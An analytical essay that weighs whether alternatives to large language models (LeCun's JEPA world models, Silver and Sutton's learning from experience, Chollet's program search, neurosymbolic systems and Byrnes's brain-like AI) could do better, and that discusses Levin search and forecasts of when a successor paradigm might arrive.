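In 1973, Levin published a method guaranteed to find answers that nobody has thought of. It runs every possible program and checks what each one produces. Levin recalls noticing that an idea similar to Andrei Kolmogorov's use of universal computers to define complexity gave an optimal algorithm, up to a constant factor, for any search problem.

It cannot finish one program before starting the next, because some never stop, so it divides its time among them. A program of length l bits gets a share of 2^(−l), which means that each extra bit halves its share. In practice, the search can proceed in rounds, doubling the total time in each. In a round that gives 3-bit programs 128 steps, 10-bit programs get one step each. If some program of l bits produces a correct answer, and running it and checking the answer take t steps, the search succeeds after roughly

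2^l · t steps.

Levin's search has no training data, so it can't be recombining what it was trained on. With Lean as the checker, it would eventually find a proof of every theorem that Lean can verify, including all those that AI systems proved in 2026. The table shows how long this could take on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, about as fast as a leading supercomputer, if the successful program takes a million steps.

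| Length of the shortest successful program | Equivalent length in typed characters | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 6 | 19 minutes |
| 100 bits | 13 | 40 billion years |
| 500 bits | 63 | 10¹³¹ years |

Levin's method would therefore take far too long to find a program as long as one line of typing. Later versions improve on the method without removing this problem. In *The fastest and shortest algorithm for all well-defined problems*, Hutter describes an algorithm that takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program that provably solves the task, plus additional terms. These include the time needed to search through possible proofs, which can be astronomical.

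*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* is more practical because it reuses the solutions to earlier tasks. If the 500-bit program needs only 50 new bits because the rest is already stored, the search becomes feasible. The method also replaces Levin's fixed shares with any probability distribution P over programs, so the search takes roughly t/P(p) time, where p is the successful program.

A trained language model supplies such a distribution. If it gives a correct 500-bit program a probability of one in a million, the search needs about a million attempts, as if the program were only 20 bits long. Pretraining and RLVR can make previously infeasible searches practical by raising that probability. An algorithm that learned from video or used explicit rules would also have to make correct programs more probable.

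Producing something new is therefore easy in principle, and a sceptic who says that LLMs can't do it has not identified what would make another algorithm better. It is more useful to compare methods by how much computation and data they need to find good answers. The sceptic's testable claim is then that LLMs need an infeasible amount of computation or data for some problems that general intelligence must solve, and that a named rival needs much less.

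Levin's method also needs a way to recognise a correct answer. It does not help to choose a worthwhile question or assess a theory that nobody can yet test, but a rival algorithm would also need some way to judge such questions and theories.

### What the brain proves

The human brain is the best support for the comparative premise. It has general intelligence, runs on about 20 watts and learns from a finite amount of experience. So some physical process can produce general intelligence, and no sound argument can show that general intelligence requires unlimited data or energy. If ordinary computers can reproduce what matters in that process, which Penrose denies, then some algorithm can produce general intelligence too.

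The case against language models is fairly strong when it comes to learning from little experience, a clearly defined ability that the human brain has to a much greater degree. Leading models train on at least 50,000 times as many tokens as a person takes in by adulthood. But nobody knows the brain's algorithm, so a company cannot build it. The brain's existence also doesn't show how hard that algorithm is to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to people.

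The brain also does not show that any particular rival to LLMs works the way the brain does. Supporters of world models can point out that children learn by watching and acting, and supporters of hybrid systems that adults use explicit rules. Defenders of LLMs can answer that, according to some theories in neuroscience, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensations, which resembles predicting the next token. These likenesses prove little, because two systems can be alike in one respect and still differ in whatever makes one of them efficient. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and LLMs could likewise reach general intelligence without resembling the brain.

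## What is the case for the proposed alternatives?

Supporters of an alternative need to show what it can do, because resembling the brain proves little. Five research programmes get most of the attention, and they address different gaps in what large language models can do.

| Programme | Main idea | What LLMs supposedly lack |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract world models (Yann LeCun) | Predict a summary of what happens next, not words or pixels | Foresight about the effects of actions |
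| Learning from experience (Richard Sutton, David Silver) | Learn by trial and error instead of from human writing | Knowledge that people don't have, and learning that never stops |
| Program search (François Chollet) | Let a neural network guide a search for short programs | Quick adaptation to new kinds of task |
| Neurosymbolic systems (Gary Marcus, Yuan Cao) | Join a neural network to explicit rules or concepts | Reliable reasoning and new concepts |
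| Brain-like AI (Steven Byrnes) | Find the learning algorithm of the human cortex | Working things out from scratch with little data |

To satisfy the comparative premise, a programme must have an ability that general intelligence needs and LLMs lack, at a realistic cost.

### Predicting summaries instead of pixels

The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022, predicts a summary of an image rather than every pixel. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a predictor forecasts the numbers for something the encoder did not receive, such as the next frame of a video. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 explained the approach in June 2026 with the example of pushing an open bottle of water. You know that the bottle may tip over, but not which way it will fall or how the light will move across it. A system that must predict every pixel spends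 much of its effort on such details.

Training needs a safeguard, because an encoder that gave every image the same numbers would make prediction trivially easy and be useless. Researchers call this failure collapse. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained their networks to minimise

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − E′(y)‖₁,

where y is a video clip, x is the same clip with patches removed, and Δ marks where the missing patches were. E is the encoder and P is the predictor. E′ is a running average of recent versions of E, which training does not adjust directly, and this helps to prevent collapse. The error counts only on the missing patches.

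After training on more than a million hours of video, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. For each task, the system receives a photograph of the goal. It uses the predictor to test many possible sequences of movements, picks the one predicted to end closest to the goal, makes the first movement, and plans again from the new camera image.

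They tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of 20 trials, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating demonstrations, succeeded in 15 and 10 per cent. The researchers helped the system by supplying photographs of two intermediate stages and by trying camera positions until one worked well. The numbers are also rough, since the system succeeded only 25 per cent of the time when the task was just to grasp the box, although moving the box requires grasping it too.

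Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, simplified the training. Their objective has two terms:

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z).

Here z is the summary of a frame, and ẑ is the model's prediction of that summary from earlier frames and the action. SIGReg is a penalty that grows as the summaries depart from a bell-shaped distribution, so the model is penalized for giving every image the same summary. The penalty's weight, λ, is 0.1. The model has about 15 million parameters, trains in a few hours on one GPU and plans up to 48 times as fast as a competing model that uses a large pretrained encoder.

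Its best-known result is a 96 per cent success rate on Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. That figure is averaged over three training runs, each tested on the same 50 cases. In each case the goal could be reached within 25 steps, and the model was allowed 50. The model plans efficiently, but it learned from 20,000 recordings of expert play, almost four million steps in all, so it is not an example of learning from little experience.

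Other groups that re-ran the model got lower scores. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) reports 88 per cent, and *Progress-JEPA* (2026) reports 83.6 per cent over ten runs. Scores fall much further when the goal is distant. In *Exploring Temporal Context-Aware Physical Grounding in Latent World Models* (2026), LeWorldModel succeeded only 16.5 per cent of the time when the goal was 75 steps away, while a newer JEPA reached 55.2 per cent. Maes's and Assran's teams both explain that errors accumulate when a model bases predictions on its own earlier ones. LeCun objects to LLMs on the same grounds. A JEPA can limit these errors by looking at the scene again and replanning, but an LLM agent can do something similar by running its code and reading the error message.

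The training objective doesn't guarantee that a JEPA learns what matters, either. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) found that an encoder's summaries could omit the objects to be moved and still meet the objective. Adding a term that trained the network to infer the action from the summaries before and after it fixed this. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) found that in parts of the workspace with little training data, planning performance peaked early and then declined slightly, while predictions kept improving. Next-token training has a similar weakness, since it can reward good predictions without teaching a network to plan.

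JEPA is less of a rival to LLMs than the argument about it suggests. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel are both built from transformers, so objections to the transformer apply to them too. Assran and colleagues also connected their encoder to an ordinary language model with seven billion parameters. On seven video question-answering tests, the combination averaged 52.3, compared with 49.1 for the same language model with the best image encoder they tried. According to 鉅亨網, LeCun wants to keep LLMs as a language layer beside the world model and would let them do programming and mathematics directly.

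General-purpose language models can already control a simulated humanoid with some success, so they have some foresight about actions. JEPA has demonstrated short-range planning. LeCun hopes such models will also plan over long periods and in abstract domains such as business, but this hasn't been demonstrated. In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Oliver Cameron of the start-up Odyssey calls today's general-purpose world models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion. LeCun expects the need for a new paradigm to be obvious to everyone by early 2027 but doesn't promise a solution by then.

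### Learning without human examples

Silver and Sutton can point to a much stronger result. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver helped to create, started with the rules of chess and no human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. A search uses these to look ahead and arrives at better move probabilities, π. The program plays a game against itself this way, and training then reduces

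(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where z is the actual result, plus a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large. The network learns to forecast the result and to choose at once the moves that it previously needed a search to find. This makes the next search better, and so on.

In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Critics said that Stockfish had played under poor conditions, but in a later match of 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. AlphaZero won while examining only about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The same design beat the best programs at Go and at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a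 game-player could be both general and strong.

AlphaZero shows that a feasible algorithm can go far beyond human knowledge without human examples. This establishes much of the comparative premise, but only for games.

Games have fixed rules, so AlphaZero could simulate them perfectly. It played 44 million games of chess in about nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. A person playing ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. A system learning to run a company cannot start again 44 million times, and any simulation of the company would leave out a great deal.

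Games also have a clear result, even when played badly. Two players who move at random will sometimes produce a winner, so AlphaZero had something to learn from at the start. A program that typed random characters into Lean would practically never produce an interesting proof, so it would have nothing to learn from. Pretraining on human text solves this problem for LLMs by making some early attempts succeed.

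In April 2025 Silver and Sutton announced an "Era of Experience". In this era, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, agents would keep learning over months or years and rely on world models. Their rewards would come from real-world measurements, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. Silver and Sutton predicted that experience would eventually far outpace human data as a source of improvement, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*.

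That prediction may well be right, but it doesn't require discarding LLMs. One of Silver and Sutton's own examples is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by itself. RLVR already applies trial and error to pretrained language models in much the same way. In May 2025, Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a pretrained model invent its own programming problems and used a program to check its answers. The model improved without any problems written by people.

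Silver's remaining distinctive claim is that human knowledge limits a system that starts from it. The original mathematics of 2026 counts against this, because models that started from human text proved things that nobody knew. Starting without human text could still work better eventually, for instance if human habits of thought hide better ones. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing this approach. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, gives its value as $5 billion, and the newsletter Transformer reports that it has no product yet.

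Sutton puts more weight on continual learning. He and Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton thinks LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that an agent must keep updating its approximations of the world because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. If they are right, AlphaZero is a poor guide to their project, because AlphaZero had a perfect simulator.

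Better evidence for Sutton's approach comes from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Sutton, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues. They trained networks on a long series of image-recognition tasks and found that they gradually lost the ability to learn. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as for a much simpler linear model. Continually resetting a few little-used units kept the networks able to learn. The experiment demonstrates that the remedy worked for these networks, but it modifies ordinary training, so developers could also try it on LLMs. Sutton also says that the ideas behind it make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but forgetting old tasks is a different problem from failing to learn new ones.

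### Searching for programs

Chollet proposes a system that solves an unfamiliar problem by writing a short program for it. For an ARC puzzle, the program would apply the puzzle's hidden rule. Levin's method of trying every program is far too slow, so a neural network would guide the search. With 100 building blocks, there are 10 billion possible five-step programs, but only 243 remain if the network can narrow each step to three plausible blocks. On this view, deep learning supplies intuition and the search supplies reasoning. The finished program applies the rule exactly, and the system can reuse parts of the program on later problems.

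DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, showed that this works on a small scale. It cycled through solving problems, adding useful pieces of its solutions to a library, and training a network to guide the next search. Starting from simple operations on lists and numbers, it found formulas for 93 per cent of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities.

LLMs have since taken over the role of the guiding network. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each ARC puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This solved about half of the public puzzles he tried, when GPT-4o alone was solving about one in twenty. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) has LLMs propose changes to programs, tests the results and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than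 the previous best method, which dated from 1969.

Chollet can reasonably count these results as support for program search. When OpenAI's o3 did well on his puzzles, he suggested that its chain of thought was a search through programs written in ordinary language. But that makes it harder to present program search as an alternative to LLMs. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Yet most of the impressive program searches since 2024 have used LLMs.

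Program search has been shown to work where examples or tests can reject a wrong program. Like Levin's method, it doesn't help where nobody can write such a test, as with a business plan. Chollet's company Ndea, founded in 2025, is betting that a system built around search will learn more efficiently than an LLM with search added.

### Joining networks to symbols

In July 2025 Marcus argued that the makers of o3 and Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI. Both models did better when they could run code, and a Python interpreter manipulates symbols by explicit rules, an approach Marcus had long recommended. Grok 4's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, rose from about 25 to about 39 per cent with tools, though these included web search as well as code. By the same reasoning, proofs that LLMs wrote with Lean's help in 2026 also support his argument.

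Marcus is right that symbolic tools make LLMs more reliable, which is evidence against the view that a neural network alone is the best design. The usual reply is that the LLM chooses what to try. Python and Lean had existed for years before they began to contribute to solving famous open problems, which happened when LLMs started writing the programs and proofs.

DeepMind tested the parts of AlphaGeometry (2024) separately, so the credit can be divided more fairly between them. A symbolic engine deduces everything it can from a diagram. When it gets stuck, a language model suggests a new point or line to add, and the engine tries again. The engine alone solved 14 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. With the language model it solved 25, close to the average for human gold medallists. So the engine could solve more than half of those 25 by itself, and for the rest the language model supplied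 steps that the engine couldn't find.

The symbolic part was not essential at that level. In July 2025, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a proof checker. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture did not depend on one either.

If an LLM with a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic, then neurosymbolic AI has been very successful, but it is not an alternative to LLM-based systems. Marcus is proposing an alternative only if he means something stronger, such as a system that stores its knowledge as explicit facts and rules. Such systems have worked in narrow fields for decades, but nobody has shown that one can match an LLM across the range of tasks that AGI requires.

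Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind, makes a stronger claim. He told Transformer that an LLM is like a net that always has small holes, however densely one weaves it. In his view, people think with a changing graph of concepts, whereas a trained LLM has fixed parameters and can only recombine what it has stored. His company, Unreasonable Labs, has raised $13.5 million and combines LLMs with symbolic procedures to propose scientific hypotheses.

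In an early trial, an engineer asked the company's system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light. It suggested a layered lattice covered in scales, like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, and it produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though neither is an expert. Scientists had been publishing papers on such lattices for decades. The trial is therefore no evidence that the system can do something LLMs can't. Cao's explanation of how people form concepts is an analogy rather than a result.

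### Copying the brain's method

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the most ambitious argument. He thinks that LLMs will never reach AGI, but that a much more powerful learning algorithm remains to be discovered, because the human cortex already runs one. He hopes that nobody discovers it soon.

Byrnes describes the cortex as more or less a single learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units whose connections start out random. The plan for the whole brain has to fit in the genome. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design that evolved in hunter-gatherers. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, whereas an LLM that had never encountered grammatical text would not start producing it.

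He infers from this that intelligence has a fairly simple core. He guesses that a computer with one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch. Getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence might take at most about 30 person-years of research.

The brain proves that general intelligence is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that a simple algorithm that needs little compute can produce it. The genome's 750 megabytes could hold a very complicated design, and even a short algorithm can be hard to find. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and Byrnes accepts that none has led to more than toy simulations.

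Some critics think that the cortex builds a predictive model much as a transformer does, and that the important differences lie in deeper parts of the brain that handle motivation and reward. If so, the cortex may not be what LLMs are missing, and AGI might be an LLM with some additions. Byrnes's hardware estimate is also disputable. If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections needed one byte, they would fill the memory of about 3,000 of the largest gaming graphics cards. Byrnes does not think a connection equals a parameter, but nobody can say what hardware the algorithm would need until the algorithm is known.

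His example of language proves less than it seems to. In 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel put simulated agents with no language in a shared world where they had to cooperate. The agents developed a simple code, combining symbols to express instructions. The code was far from a human language, but it suggests that neural networks can invent a language if training rewards communication instead of imitation.

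Part of Byrnes's case against LLMs is also out of date. He wrote in 2025 that imitating text gives them a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge, and that it was unclear how to get much beyond it. The mathematical results of 2026 went beyond that ceiling. His prediction that LLMs will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help is still open.

Byrnes has an existence proof for the ability, argues by analogy that the algorithm is simple, and makes a bet about the resources it would need. He comes closest to naming something that general intelligence needs and LLMs do badly, but he has no algorithm that a company could use.

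### How soon could a successor arrive?

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI need not be far away even if LLMs cannot reach it. The transformer was nine years old, and modern deep learning, by his dating, was sixteen. He gave a 25 per cent chance that an advance as big as the transformer would arrive within three years, and an advance as big as deep learning within five.

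His figures come from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted s years will probably last about s more. Suppose that today is equally likely to be any moment in the interval between one breakthrough and the next. There is then a one in four chance that we are already in the last quarter of the interval. If we are, the s years so far make up at least three-quarters of it, so at most s/3 years remain. More generally, the chance that the successor arrives within t years is

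t/(s + t).

| Size of the advance | Within 3 years | Within 9 years | Within 27 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (s = 9) | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Deep learning (s = 16) | 16% | 36% | 63% |

The rule therefore supports both an early date and a late one. It gives a 25 per cent chance that the next advance as big as the transformer will take more than 27 years. The rule is still enough for Alexander, who only wants to show that needing a new paradigm is no reason to ignore the next few years.

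Still, the rule is a weak basis for a forecast, because the result depends on which advance one counts from. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes chain of thought, which dates from 2024 and would give a 25 per cent chance of an equal advance within eight months. If one counts from neural networks, which date from the 1950s, the same chance would cover more than 20 years. Choosing between them requires knowing how big a change AGI needs, and LeCun, Marcus and their opponents disagree about that.

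An advance as important as the transformer might also fail to supply the missing ability. According to the publication Transformer, Demis Hassabis thinks there is a roughly 50 per cent chance that AGI still needs "one or two big ideas". If AGI needs two independent ideas as big as the transformer, the rule gives only a 6 per cent chance that both will arrive within three years.

History is not much help in testing the rule. On Alexander's list, the next landmark after the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 is modern deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the rule in 1976 would have estimated a 25 per cent chance of a successor by 1979 and about a 21 per cent chance of none before 2010, so this one long wait doesn't refute it.

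Alexander answers two further objections. The next discovery should take longer if the easiest ones come first, but he expects the growing number of researchers to make up for this. Although ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, he thinks companies could scale up a new method much faster because they already have the computers. That seems right for a method that uses the same chips and data. It is less convincing for world models, which need a kind of video so scarce that start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

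He also expects that if scaling LLMs stopped working, companies would spend a few months trying the alternatives they already had and then carry on. Companies are already looking for alternatives, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures. But Meta worked on JEPA for years with plenty of computing power, and the result was a promising method for short robot tasks. A few months seems optimistic unless one of the proposals has advanced well beyond its published results.

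### Could language models find their own successor?

Alexander expects progress to speed up once AI systems contribute to research. Similarly, Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast because LLMs might discover the missing algorithm even if they cannot become AGI themselves.

LLMs have already improved the methods used to train them. AlphaEvolve made one of the basic calculations in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by about 1 per cent. Inventing a new kind of learning would be a much larger advance, and Byrnes doubts that LLMs will achieve it. He doesn't think they will become good enough to work as independent researchers, so he expects them to remain helpful research tools, like a good programming library.

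In 2025 he compared the simple core of intelligence to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which might look elegant afterwards and still be extremely hard to find. This was meant to explain how so many researchers could have missed it. Alpöge and Claude have since found a proof, so his comparison now supports the opposite view. If discovering the brain's algorithm is that sort of problem, LLMs may be well suited to it.

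Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, however, whereas a new learning algorithm may look worse than the old one at first, even if it would eventually do better. The transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale, so a small experiment would have understated it. Neural networks lost out to hand-written rules in the 1970s and needed decades of faster computers and more data to recover. An automated search that kept only what beat the best current LLM could therefore discard an algorithm that would later surpass it.

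An AI researcher would need to judge which disappointing results deserve a larger experiment. People are not very good at this either, and an LLM could run far more small experiments than they can. But each large experiment takes computing power that a company could use to improve its existing models, so even a very fast researcher could not try everything.
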